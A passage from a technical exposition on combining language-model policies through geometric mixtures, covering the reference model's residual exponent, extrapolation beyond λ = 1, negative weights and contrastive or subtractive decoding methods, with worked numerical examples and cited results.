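Nobody can sum S(x) over all responses, so samplers normalize at every token instead. This gives a different distribution because the normalizers depend on the text so far. Suppose again that A and B share their first token. Both policies give that token a probability of 0.833, and so does the token-level mixture. After that token, one policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so the normalizer is 0.6. The token-level sampler divides by 0.6, so the disagreement doesn't affect the first token's probability. Hunt and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from the averaged Q-function a term that accumulates the values of −log S expected at later steps. In the example the term is −log 0.6 = 0.511, so the correction multiplies 0.833 by 0.6 to give 0.5. The token that starts C keeps its 0.167 because no disagreement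 follows it. These two numbers add up to S = 2/3, and dividing them by S gives 0.75 and 0.25, as in the exact mixture. The method is optimal when the policies and the correction term are exact. In large problems, however, a network has to learn the term, and Hunt and colleagues warn that this becomes much harder with more than two policies.

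## The exponent left on the reference model

Most of the results so far assumed the weights sum to one. For any other weights, the optimal mixture also contains the factor π_ref^(1−W), whose exponent is called the *residual exponent*. Leaving this factor out can move the policy in the wrong direction.

### Why the exponents always sum to one

Each single-objective policy π_i has π_ref as a factor, so the product ∏ π_i^(w_i) contains π_ref^W, where W = Σ w_i. The optimal policy for the weighted sum contains π_ref only to the first power, so the full formula multiplies the product by π_ref^(1−W). The exponents w_i and 1 − W therefore always add up to 1.

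In the Bayesian reading, two single-objective policies are posteriors with the same prior but different evidence. Multiplying them counts each piece of evidence once but the prior twice, so we have to divide by the prior once.

The next table shows this for the running example with a weight of 1 on each reward, so that W = 2.

| Response | π_ref | π_1 π_2 | Bare product, normalized | π_1 π_2 / π_ref | Optimum |
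|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thorough | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.409 | 0.156 | 0.346 |
| B, terse | 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.409 | 0.156 | 0.346 |
| C, short but sufficient | 0.2 | 0.0278 | 0.182 | 0.139 | 0.308 |
| Total | 1 | 0.153 | 1 | 0.451 | 1 |

C has the highest total reward, 2.773 against 2.197 for A and B, and the optimum raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.308. The bare product lowers it to 0.182. The reference model makes C half as likely as A, so the second copy of the reference model in the bare product halves C's odds relative to A, which more than cancels C's advantage in reward. The bare product scores 0.041 below the optimum on the objective, while the untrained reference model scores 0.030 below.

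The bare product also depends on how many ways there are to phrase an answer. Suppose C is two interchangeable phrasings with the same rewards, and every model splits C's probability evenly between them. In the bare product, each phrasing then has a quarter of C's former weight before normalization. The two together have half, and after normalization C's probability falls from 0.182 to 0.1. With exponents that sum to one, each phrasing has half of C's former weight, so C's probability stays at 0.308.

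### Four cases

| Weights | W | Optimal mixture, before normalization | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | π_1^(1/2) π_2^(1/2) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | π_ref^(1/2) π_1^(1/4) π_2^(1/4) | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.224 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | π_ref π_1 / π_2 | 0.936 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | π_1 π_2 / π_ref | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.308 |

When W = 1, the reference model drops out, and one can generate text without it.

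When W is between 0 and 1, the mixture includes the reference model with weight 1 − W. The reference model is the optimal policy for a reward of zero, so we can treat it as one more single-objective policy. If the weights on the rewards are non-negative, the result is an ordinary geometric mixture of K + 1 policies.

When opposing weights add up to zero, the reference model keeps its full exponent of 1, and the other policies contribute only a ratio. Without the reference model, any two responses y for which π_1(y) = π_2(y) would be equally likely, even if one was fluent and the other gibberish.

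When W is above 1, the mixture divides by a power of the reference model. This favors responses that training made more likely over those that were likely from the start.

One identity covers all four cases. Multiplying each policy's loss identity by its weight and adding, without assuming that W = 1, gives

E_π[r_w] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β Σ w_i log Z_i − β [Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i) + (1 − W) KL(π‖π_ref)].

The optimal policy therefore minimizes the bracket. For W above 1, the last term decreases as the policy moves away from the reference model. This does not drive the policy away without limit, because each divergence contains the same term E_π[log π], and the coefficients of these terms add up to one, as in the ordinary problem.

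*DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows the same cancellation in image generators that turn noise into a picture in small steps. With one teacher model and a factor λ above 1 on its implicit reward, the loss at each step is λ times the squared distance to the teacher minus λ − 1 times the squared distance to the reference model. The coefficients on the squared distances add up to λ − (λ − 1) = 1, so the loss still has a unique minimum.

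### Rescaling all the weights

Multiplying every weight by a positive factor c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by c, because both replace r_w/β with c r_w/β. For example, weights of 1 and 1 at β = 1 give the same policy as weights of 1/2 and 1/2 at β = 1/2. The ratios of the weights set the trade-off between rewards, and their overall scale sets how strongly the combined reward shifts the policy away from the reference model.

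Applying the mixture formula to both sets of weights gives

π_cw ∝ π_ref^(1−c) π_w^c.

A single model trained on the combined reward is therefore enough to obtain every other scale. With only one reward and a weight of λ, this is the formula that Liu and colleagues call decoding-time realignment (DeRa):

π_λ ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) π_1^λ.

The formula gives the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. In general, it gives the policy for a KL coefficient of β/λ. In the running example, λ = 1/2 gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and λ = 2 gives (0.9, 0.011, 0.089). Liu and colleagues apply the formula to each next-token distribution by adding λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's.

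Increasing c never lowers the average combined reward, but each further unit of reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence from the reference model. The derivative with respect to c is Var(r_w)/β for the reward and c Var(r_w)/β² for the divergence. At scale c, a small gain in reward therefore adds c/β nats of divergence per unit of reward, and doubling the weights doubles this ratio.

Sampling at a lower temperature is different from lowering the KL coefficient. Applied to whole responses, a temperature of 1/2 squares the probabilities of π_1 and normalizes them. The exponents then add up to 2, so the result includes the reference model's probabilities squared. In the example, this gives (0.942, 0.012, 0.047), while halving the KL coefficient makes C almost twice as likely, at 0.089.

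A mixture may need a W above 1 even when the intended weights sum to one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use the formula with the residual exponent to predict what training on a new reward would produce. They point out that some of their training recipes discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on an average of several rewards moves about as far from the reference model as a model trained on one. But the average of the individual models' log-ratios is smaller, because weakly correlated log-ratios partly cancel. *PoEM* therefore multiplies the weights by a factor that restores the typical size of a single model's log-ratio. For an equal average of 16 uncorrelated log-ratios of the same size, this factor is √16 = 4, which leaves an exponent of −3 on the reference model.

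### Training a model on the extrapolated mixture

Computing the residual factor at decoding requires running the reference model as well as the trained ones. Training a single network to imitate the mixture avoids this. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does so with on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates responses and training pulls its probabilities toward a teacher's. The paper treats log(π_teacher/π_ref) as a reward, multiplies it by λ and subtracts the KL penalty. The optimum is DeRa's formula with the teacher as the trained policy. At λ = 1 the reference model cancels and the student copies the teacher.

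In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues used as the teacher a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student was the same model before that training. The teacher averaged 46.0% on four sets of competition problems, while the student reached 46.5% at λ = 1 and 48.0% at λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so stopping its training too early probably does not fully explain the student's gain. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits tokens whose log-ratio is erroneously high.

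Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried much larger values in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. Their reference model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the trained model was a version of it that gave shorter and more accurate answers. They trained the reference model for 200 steps to match the mixture.

| Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0 | 12,602 |
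| Trained model | 37.5 | 8,520 |
| λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 10,678 |
| λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 8,091 |
| λ = 2 | 37.5 | 7,441 |
| λ = 5 | 31.3 | 6,297 |
| λ = 10 | 29.6 | 6,004 |

The answers keep getting shorter as λ rises, but accuracy eventually falls back to the reference model's level. The test has only 30 problems, with eight attempts at each, so the standard error is at least 3 points. The peak at λ = 1.5 could be due to chance, but the decline by λ = 10 is harder to explain that way.

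By the formula, errors should matter more at large weights. If the trained models' log-probabilities are wrong by at most L, then for non-negative weights the mixture's log-probabilities are wrong by at most 2WL. The linear bound on the loss grows from 2βL at W = 1 to 2WβL, and the quadratic bound from βL²/2 to W²βL²/2, so a flaw that is harmless at W = 1 can dominate at W = 10.

The choice of reference model also matters once λ differs from 1. When the teacher is larger than the student, Yang and colleagues get better results by dividing by the teacher's starting model instead of the student's. This agrees with the earlier formula for different reference models, because only dividing by the teacher's starting model recovers the reward the teacher was trained on.

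Lin and colleagues deliberately worsen the reference model, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision. They analyze an idealized case in which the worse model is the original reference model tilted against the reward. If ρ is the worse model's tilt, where 0 gives the original and 1 gives the teacher, the effective λ is 1 + (λ − 1)(1 − ρ). With λ = 2 and ρ = −0.5, the effective λ is 2.5. In this idealized case, setting λ to 2.5 with the original reference model gives exactly the same policy. Any benefit beyond that of a larger λ must come from features of real models that the analysis leaves out.

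### Three treatments of weights that do not sum to one

When the weights on the combined policies do not sum to one, we can keep the residual factor, divide the weights by their sum, or omit the reference model, but each choice solves a different problem.

| Treatment | Exponent on π_i | Exponent on π_ref | Objective it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the residual | w_i | 1 − W | E_π[r_w] − β KL(π‖π_ref) |
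| Divide by the sum | w_i/W | 0 | E_π[r_w] − Wβ KL(π‖π_ref) |
| Omit the reference | w_i | 0 | E_π[r_w] − β KL(π‖q), with q ∝ π_ref^W |

Dekoninck and colleagues' model arithmetic framework minimizes Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i) over distributions π. The solution raises each policy π_i to the power w_i/W, where W is the sum of the weights. If the models are single-objective policies, this amounts to keeping the KL penalty from every training objective, for a total weight of W. Doubling every weight then doubles both the rewards and the penalty, so the optimal policy stays the same. This suits weights that express only relative importance, but it discards any information in their overall scale.

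The bare product, which omits the reference model, has the right reward and coefficient but the wrong reference measure, π_ref^W instead of π_ref. The powers π_ref^W do not sum to one, but we can normalize them to get a distribution q, because *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that multiplying a reference measure by a constant only adds a constant to the objective. For W = 2 in the running example, q is (0.444, 0.444, 0.111). The bare product raises C's probability from 0.111 to 0.182, still below its original 0.2. Under the original penalty, the bare product is optimal for r_w + β(W − 1) log π_ref, which for W above 1 adds a bonus for responses to which the reference model already gives high probability.

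The next table shows the probability of C under each treatment, with equal weights of three different sizes.

| Treatment | Weights 1/4 and 1/4 | Weights 1/2 and 1/2 | Weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the residual | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.308 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Omit the reference | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.182 |

With the residual factor, C becomes more likely as the weights grow, as it should, because it has the highest combined reward. Without the reference model, C becomes less likely as the weights grow. As both weights approach zero, the correct policy returns to the reference model, while the bare product approaches equal probability for every response, which for a language model would mean a string of random tokens.

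Model arithmetic can also express the optimal policy if the user includes the reference model as a term with weight 1 − W. The weights then sum to one, so dividing by their sum has no effect. Dekoninck and colleagues use one such formula without mentioning a KL penalty. To make a model's answers more formal, they take twice a model prompted to be formal and subtract the unprompted model, which is DeRa's formula at λ = 2.

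Dekoninck and colleagues also leave the sum of the weights unchanged when they add a classifier, which gives each text a probability C of having some attribute. They add a term for the distribution proportional to C and subtract a term of equal weight for a uniform distribution. A language model M guided by a classifier with strength λ therefore keeps its exponent of 1. For the choice of the next token, the result is proportional to M C^λ, which is the KL-optimal policy for the reward log C with M as the reference model and a KL coefficient of 1/λ.

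Dividing by the sum W requires W to be positive. Division is impossible at W = 0, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that a negative W would turn the problem into maximizing a KL divergence, which has no meaningful solution. The residual formula doesn't have this restriction because its exponents sum to one for every W.

### Why a uniform reference model hides the difference

If the reference model gives every response the same probability, any power of it is a constant and cancels when we normalize. The bare product is then optimal for every W. In the running example with a uniform reference model, the weights (1, 1) give C a probability of 16/34, or 0.471, with or without the residual factor.

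This is the usual setting of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, so one can multiply powers of policies there without tracking a reference model. This does not work for language models.

The reference probabilities of a language model also vary far more than those in the running example. Suppose a 20-token answer and a 40-token answer both average one nat per token, or a probability of about 0.37 per token. The shorter answer is then e^20, or about 500 million, times as likely as the longer one under the reference model. A bare product with W = 2 multiplies these odds by another 500 million. Leaving out the residual factor can therefore produce a strong, unintended preference for short answers.

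### When the weights are too large

An optimal policy exists for any finite weights if the set of responses is finite. If the set is infinite, a large W can make the partition function infinite even when every single-objective policy exists.

Suppose responses differ only in length n = 1, 2, 3, …, the reference model gives length n probability (1/2)^n, and β = 1. Let the reward be n log 1.5, so that exp(r) = 1.5^n. At weight 1, the terms of the partition function are (1.5/2)^n = 0.75^n, which sum to 3. The optimal policy exists, and its responses have an average length of 4, compared with 2 for the reference model. At weight 2, the terms are (2.25/2)^n = 1.125^n, which grow without limit, so there is no optimal policy.

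The limit is the weight at which 1.5^w reaches 2, about 1.71. The optimum's average length grows sharply as the weight approaches this limit, from 12.3 at weight 1.5 to about 260 at weight 1.7.

The other two treatments don't reveal the problem. Dividing the weight by the sum of the weights gives the same policy as weight 1. The bare product π_1² reduces the average length from 4 tokens at weight 1 to 2.3, even though the weight on a reward for length has doubled.

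Mixing next-token probabilities also hides the lack of an optimal policy. In this example, the reference model stops after each token with probability 1/2, and the policy for weight 1 stops with probability 1/4. At weight 2, DeRa's token-level formula gives (1/4)²/(1/2) = 1/8 for stopping and (3/4)²/(1/2) = 9/8 for continuing. Normalizing these gives a stopping probability of 0.1 and an average length of 10. Each step has finitely many options, so the sampler always produces a valid distribution, even when no optimal policy exists.

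Real systems limit the length of a response, which guarantees that an optimum exists but not that it is sensible. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, responses from the optimal policy at weight 2 average about 992 tokens. Raising the limit to 2,000 would raise the average by 1,000 tokens, so the limit, not the reward, determines how long the responses are.

The same failure can occur with continuous outputs. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, apply DeRa to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution. The mixture of two Gaussians is again Gaussian, and the inverse of its variance is

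(1 − λ)/σ_ref² + λ/σ_1².

For λ between 0 and 1 this is always positive. Above 1 it can be zero or negative, and then no such distribution exists. At λ = 2, for example, the distribution exists only if the trained model's variance is less than twice the reference model's.

The problem disappears if the two variances are equal. *GFD-OPD* (2026) notes that extrapolation then moves only the mean, so the result is a valid distribution for every λ. Manujith and colleagues also set the variances equal in their theorem, although their derivation allows them to differ. Their images still deteriorate well above λ = 1. They also give a more likely explanation, which is that the images show the artifacts expected from training with too weak a penalty.

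### Weights that are always safe

Non-negative weights with W ≤ 1 never cause this failure. If every single-objective policy exists, so does the optimal policy for the weighted sum.

The proof treats the reference model as the policy for a reward of zero, with weight 1 − W. All the weights are then non-negative and sum to one. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the exponentials:

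exp(Σ w_i r_i/β) ≤ (1 − W) + Σ w_i exp(r_i/β).

Averaging both sides over responses from the reference model gives

Z_w ≤ (1 − W) + Σ w_i Z_i,

which is finite because every Z_i is. The optimum also needs a finite average reward. The function that equals t exp(t) for positive t and zero otherwise is convex too, so the same argument shows that large positive rewards contribute a finite amount. Negative rewards cannot cause trouble, because |t| exp(t) is at most 1/e when t is negative.

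For two rewards, these weights form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Weights outside the triangle may or may not have an optimum, depending on how the rewards combine. In the length example, a second reward equal to −n log 1.5 cancels the first at weights (1, 1), so the optimum is the reference model even though W = 2. If the second reward is instead a copy of the first, the same weights have no optimum.

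## Negative weights

A negative weight turns a reward into a penalty. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and −1 on brevity, the objective is E_π[r_1 − r_2] − β KL(π‖π_ref), so scoring one point lower on brevity is worth as much as scoring one point higher on helpfulness. A weight of zero would make brevity irrelevant. The derivation of the mixture formula does not require positive weights, so the optimum is still π_ref^(1−W) ∏ π_i^(w_i), normalized, with any negatively weighted policy in the denominator.

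### Reversing one reward

Take a single reward with a weight of −1. Then W = −1, the exponent on the reference model is 2, and the formula gives π_ref²/π_i. Substituting the tilted policy for π_i confirms this:

π_ref²/π_i = π_ref² Z_i / [π_ref exp(r_i/β)] = Z_i π_ref exp(−r_i/β).

Z_i is the same for every response, so normalization removes it, and the result is the policy that training on −r_i would give with the same reference model and β. One of the two factors of π_ref cancels the π_ref in π_i, and the other appears in every optimal policy.

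The next table shows three mixtures with a negative weight on brevity. The first row shows the helpfulness policy for comparison. S is the total before normalization.

| Weights on r_1 and r_2 | Mixture | A | B | C | Average r_1 | Average r_2 | KL from π_ref | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | π_1 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 1.879 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 1 |
| 0, −1 | π_ref²/π_2 | 0.809 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 1.918 | 0.338 | 0.367 | 2.373 |
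| 1, −1 | π_ref π_1/π_2 | 0.936 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 2.130 | 0.098 | 0.685 | 3.844 |
| 2, −1 | π_1²/π_2 | 0.975 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 2.175 | 0.036 | 0.809 | 6.926 |

Reversing brevity gives nearly the same policy as training for helpfulness, because helpfulness and brevity rank A and B in opposite orders. The policies differ on C, which has a probability of 0.167 under helpfulness training but only 0.101 under reversed brevity, because C's brevity now counts against it.

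DeRa's formula also gives the reversed policy at λ = −1, although Liu and colleagues use positive values in their experiments. This policy is optimal when the reward changes sign and the KL penalty keeps its coefficient β. Liu and colleagues describe λ as changing the KL coefficient from β to β/λ, but that description does not apply to negative λ. A coefficient of −β would reward divergence from the reference model, and the formula would then give the worst policy for that objective.

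### Why the optimum is still unique

Expected reward is linear in the policy, whatever the signs of the weights, so all of the objective's curvature comes from the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues note that this penalty makes the objective strictly concave for any β above zero. The objective therefore has at most one maximum.

This is less obvious when we write the problem as one of staying close to some policies and away from others. For reversed brevity, the optimal policy minimizes

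2 KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_2).

The second term rewards distance from π_2, but the coefficients on E_π[log π] still sum to one (2 − 1 = 1), as they do when the weights sum to more than one.

Model arithmetic, the framework of Dekoninck and colleagues, needs weights with a positive sum because it has no reference term to keep this sum at one. With π_2 alone at a weight of −1, it would maximize KL(π‖π_2). This divergence is convex in π, so its maximum lies at a corner of the probability simplex, where π puts all its probability on the response that π_2 makes least likely. For a real language model, that response would be a nonsensical string. In the example it is A, and the divergence is log 12 = 2.485.

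With weights of 1 and −1 and no reference term, the E_π[log π] terms cancel. The objective becomes the average of log(π_1/π_2), and the best policy always gives the response with the highest ratio, however improbable that response is under both models.

### What negative weights give up

For non-negative weights that sum to one, S is at most one. If some weights are negative, S can exceed one even when the weights sum to one, and it reaches 6.9 in the table. For a plain reversal, S is at least one, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ π_ref²/π_i ≥ 1. The same bound holds whenever only one exponent is positive. With several positive exponents and a negative exponent, S can be above or below one. For example, it was 0.451 for the product π_1 π_2/π_ref.

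The interpretation of −β log S as the score lost by sharing one policy fails too. With weights of 2 and −1, the weighted sum of the best separate scores is 2 × 1.569 − 1.569 = 1.569, while the best score for the combined reward is 3.504, so the "loss" is −1.935. It is negative because the weighted sum subtracts the best attainable score on brevity, and a policy that avoids brevity loses less than that.

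With a negative weight, the mixture is no longer a compromise between the models. Non-negative weights that sum to one keep its odds between any two responses within the range of the separate models' odds. Suppose the helpfulness policy gives odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and the brevity policy gives 1 to 9. The mixture with weights 2 and −1 then gives 729 to 1. This is so far past the helpfulness policy's odds that the mixture has a lower helpfulness reward after the KL penalty, at 1.365 against 1.569 for the helpfulness policy.

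The most serious loss is that the optimum may not exist. An upper bound on a reward guarantees an optimum for that reward, but its reverse needs a lower bound, and a length penalty has none. Take the earlier example in which the reference model gives length n probability (1/2)^n and β = 1, but let the reward be −n log 2, which favors brevity. The brevity policy exists. It is proportional to (1/4)^n, and its responses average 1.33 tokens. Reversing it gives

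π_ref²/π_i ∝ (1/4)^n / (1/4)^n = 1,

so every length from one to infinity would have to be equally likely, which is impossible. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the first N lengths scores log N on the reversed objective, so a longer limit is always better. With a limit of 1,000 tokens an optimum exists, but its responses average 500.5 tokens, compared with 2 for the reference model.

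Making the weights sum to one does not guarantee a valid distribution. If π_1 equals the reference model, weights of 2 and −1 give the same impossible distribution. One has to check the combined reward itself. The distribution is valid whenever every reward with a positive weight is bounded above and every reward with a negative weight is bounded below.

### Small probabilities in the denominator

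If each policy is exactly optimal for its reward, a negative weight reverses that reward exactly. But trained policies are least accurate on the responses they rarely produce, which are the ones a reversed policy favors.

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the exact brevity policy gives response A a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. Early in training, the model still resembles the reference model, so it samples A often and training lowers A's probability. Once A is rare, the model never samples it again, so training doesn't determine whether its probability settles at 10^−8 or 10^−12. This difference doesn't matter for a brevity model, but it changes A's unnormalized weight in the reversed policy by a factor of 10,000.

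A single bad value can then dominate. Suppose that β is 1 again and that the running example has a fourth response, a string of gibberish with a reference probability of one in a million. Suppose also that exact training for brevity would leave this probability unchanged, but the trained model gives the gibberish a probability of 10^−12. The equal mixture of the two trained policies barely changes, because the gibberish is negligible either way. In the reversed policy, the gibberish has a weight of (10^−6)²/10^−12 = 1, compared with a total of 2.373 for the other three responses, so the policy produces gibberish 30% of the time. The reversed policy falls 3.74 short of the optimum for reversed brevity, while the untrained reference model falls only 0.45 short.

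With negative weights, the bound on the error in the mixture's log-probabilities grows from 2WL to 2L Σ|w_i|. The bound for weights of 2 and −1 is therefore three times the bound for weights of one half each, even though both pairs sum to one. However, an error that two models share partly cancels when one of them has a negative weight, and cancels completely when the weights are 1 and −1.

### Whether training for a reward also teaches its reverse

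Shi and colleagues are more optimistic about negative weights. They found that reversing a safety objective made a model's outputs less safe, whereas averaging parameters with the same weights produced no meaningful text. They conclude that a model tuned for a reward has also learned its negative, so training a separate model on the reversed reward is unnecessary.

For an exact optimum, this follows from the formula, since the log-ratio that recovers r also gives −r. For a trained model, a shift in the expected direction is good evidence that the log-ratio has the right sign on ordinary responses, but weaker evidence about its size, which matters when we divide by π_i. A stricter test would compare π_ref²/π_i with a model trained on −r_i, including how far each moves from the reference model.

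The claim is also more plausible for DPO than for reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of responses, and the rejected response in each pair is a direct example of low reward. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so bad responses disappear from its data as training succeeds. But DPO still has no data on responses outside its pairs, such as the gibberish in the example.

### Training a separate negative policy

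Two recent methods avoid the problem by training the policy that goes into the denominator. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy toward high returns and another toward low returns, for robots and self-driving cars. It weights the first policy's training examples by the sigmoid σ(r/β) instead of the exponential, and the second's by 1 − σ(r/β). Both weights lie between 0 and 1, and their ratio is exp(r/β), so dividing the first policy by the second recovers the exponential tilt without using large weights in training.

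For the brevity reward in the running example, the policy trained toward high returns is (0.278, 0.500, 0.222) and the one trained toward low returns is (0.714, 0.143, 0.143). Dividing the first by the second gives the correct proportions, 1 : 9 : 4, and no probability is tiny. The low-return policy also has plenty of bad examples to learn from, since its training emphasizes them. The full method uses exponents of 1 + ω on the high-return policy and −ω on the low-return policy, where ω sets how strongly the result favors high returns. The result differs slightly from the standard optimum because it is optimal for a penalty toward the reference model reweighted by σ(r/β), not toward the reference model itself.

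*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* applies a similar idea to language models with several rewards. Its method, PRISM, trains one policy per reward and a single negative policy for a penalty that is large whenever any reward is low, however high the others are. The weights, including the negative one, must sum to one, so the reference model cancels. Reversing the other policies would not produce this negative policy, because the penalty is not a weighted sum of the rewards.

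In the tests that vary the reward weights, the negative policy has a weight of −0.05, and its benefit is correspondingly modest. On a benchmark where models call software tools, removing the negative policy lowered the share of correctly formatted answers from 95.2% to 94.9%. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 34.8% under one scoring method and from 53.5% to 52.8% under another.

### Subtracting an unwanted trait

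Most methods that put a model in the denominator use one with an unwanted trait rather than one trained for a reward. Developers get this model by prompting for the trait, fine-tuning on examples of it, or picking a weaker model. The algebra is the same, because any model with the same support as the reference model is optimal for the reward defined by its log-ratio to the reference model. Giving that reward a negative weight penalizes whatever distinguishes the model from the reference model.

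The two kinds of subtraction can still give very different results. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a response is formal, and someone wants informal responses. Reversing a policy trained on log p at β = 1 multiplies the reference probabilities by 1/p, which favors a response with p = 0.5 over one with p = 0.99 by a factor of only about 2. A policy trained on log(1 − p), the reward for informality, would favor it by a factor of 50. Among clearly informal responses, however, reversal favors p = 10^−6 over p = 10^−3 by a factor of 1,000, while the reward for informality hardly distinguishes them.

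The main subtractive methods differ in which model they subtract and in whether the exponents sum to one.

| Method | Model in the denominator | Combination at each token | Sum of exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | The same model with no prompt or a negative prompt | π_prompt^γ / π_neg^(γ−1) | 1 |
| DExperts | A model fine-tuned on unwanted text | π_ref (π_+/π_−)^α | 1 |
| Contrastive decoding | A much smaller model | π_large/π_small | 0 |

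*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) took classifier-free guidance from image generation and applied it to language models to make them follow prompts more closely. If the denominator is the unprompted model, this is DeRa's formula with that model as the reference, so the negative exponent comes from the prompted model's weight γ being above one, not from a negative weight. With a negative prompt, one can treat the negatively prompted model either as the reference or as a policy with weight 1 − γ. Both give the same distribution because the exponents sum to one.

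*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combines a base model with two fine-tuned models, an "expert" on wanted text and an "anti-expert" on unwanted text. The expert has weight α and the anti-expert has weight −α, so the base model keeps an exponent of 1. The fine-tuned models can be smaller than the base model. If both were fine-tuned from the same small model, that model cancels out of the formula for different reference models, which leaves exactly this combination.

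Liu, Sap and colleagues also tried the anti-expert alone. With α = 2, this puts an exponent of 3 on the base model and −2 on the anti-expert. In a test of avoiding toxic text with GPT-2, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 19% with the anti-expert alone and to 13% with both the expert and the anti-expert. Perplexity, which measures how surprising another language model finds the text, rose from 25 to 52 with the anti-expert alone, but only to 32 with both. They attribute the difference to a less effective contrast. Both fine-tuned models learned from online comments, so the features typical of such comments cancel when the two are used together. Using the anti-expert alone penalizes those features as well as toxicity.

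Subtracting a model of one trait does not guarantee text with the opposite trait. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, subtracting a model of negative movie reviews made only 4% of continuations positive. Adding a model of positive reviews raised this to 36%.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses no reference term. It searches for text with the highest ratio between its probabilities under a large model and a small one, because repetition and other faults are more common in small models. Here the copies of E_π[log π] cancel and, as expected, the method can favor tokens that are improbable under both models. In one of the paper's examples, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" has a probability of 3 × 10^−9 under the large model and 8 × 10^−14 under the small one. Its log-ratio of about 10.6 is higher than that of every sensible token, including the correct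 answer, "1961".

Their remedy is a plausibility constraint, which excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. Keeping a reference model would also have helped. If the large model is the reference, its exponent becomes 2, and "NetMessage" gets a weight of about 0.0001. "1961" gets a weight above 0.1, because its probability is 0.1 under the large model and lower under the small one. But the small weights can still add up across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) also adds a plausibility threshold to classifier-free guidance, even though its exponents sum to one, and acknowledges that this departs from the probabilistic interpretation.

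*Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proposes a different remedy, subtracting probabilities instead of their logarithms. The new probability of a token is p − λ(p_neg − p), where p comes from a neutral prompt and p_neg from the negative one. This is at most (1 + λ)p, so a very unlikely token stays unlikely. But it can be negative when p_neg is much larger than p, and the formula does not give the KL-optimal policy for a penalized reward.

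### Results from subtractive methods

An early test by Dekoninck and colleagues shows how much subtraction can help beyond prompting. They cut 1,000 negative movie reviews to their first 32 tokens and had models continue them in a positive tone. A classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1.

| Setup | Sentiment, Llama-2-13b | Perplexity, Llama-2-13b | Sentiment, Pythia-12b | Perplexity, Pythia-12b |
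|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.201 | 13.1 | 0.210 | 24.1 |
| Positive prompt | 0.264 | 12.4 | 0.221 | 22.7 |
| Positive prompt minus 0.6 × negative prompt | 0.398 | 12.9 | 0.353 | 30.3 |
| Positive prompt minus 0.96 × union | 0.393 | 10.2 | 0.337 | 22.9 |

Subtracting the negatively prompted model helped both models more than the positive prompt did, though it made Pythia's text noticeably less fluent. Model arithmetic divides the weights, 1 and −0.6, by their sum, 0.4. The exponents are therefore 2.5 and −1.5, which makes the subtraction stronger than it would be with an exponent of −0.6.

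The last row subtracts the union of the two prompted models. This keeps the denominator at least as large as the positive model's probability, so a token that is very unlikely under the negative model gets no boost. Sentiment was about as good, and the text was more fluent. These 2023 models are far weaker than current ones and responded poorly to a plain prompt.

More recent results are mixed. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) reports results for a version of contrastive decoding that keeps answers faithful to a supplied text. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it scored an average of 6.5 points higher than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It led every other method by at least 2.0 points. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026), a method that alters the audio input for the subtracted run raised one model's average on a benchmark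 from 69.6% to 82.7%. It raised a second model's average by only 1.1 points, and on another benchmark it lowered a third model's score from 75.0% to 73.9%.

Even when scores improve, the subtraction may not be the cause. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied three methods meant to stop models from describing objects that are not in an image, in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. Each method runs the model again on a degraded input and subtracts the result, usually with exponents of 2 and −1, the same as in a reversed reward. The subtraction is meant to lower the model's confidence mainly when the object is absent. For the method that adds noise to the image, the correction was no better than chance at telling wrong "yes" answers from right ones. Another method made the model more confident in the wrong answers on average.

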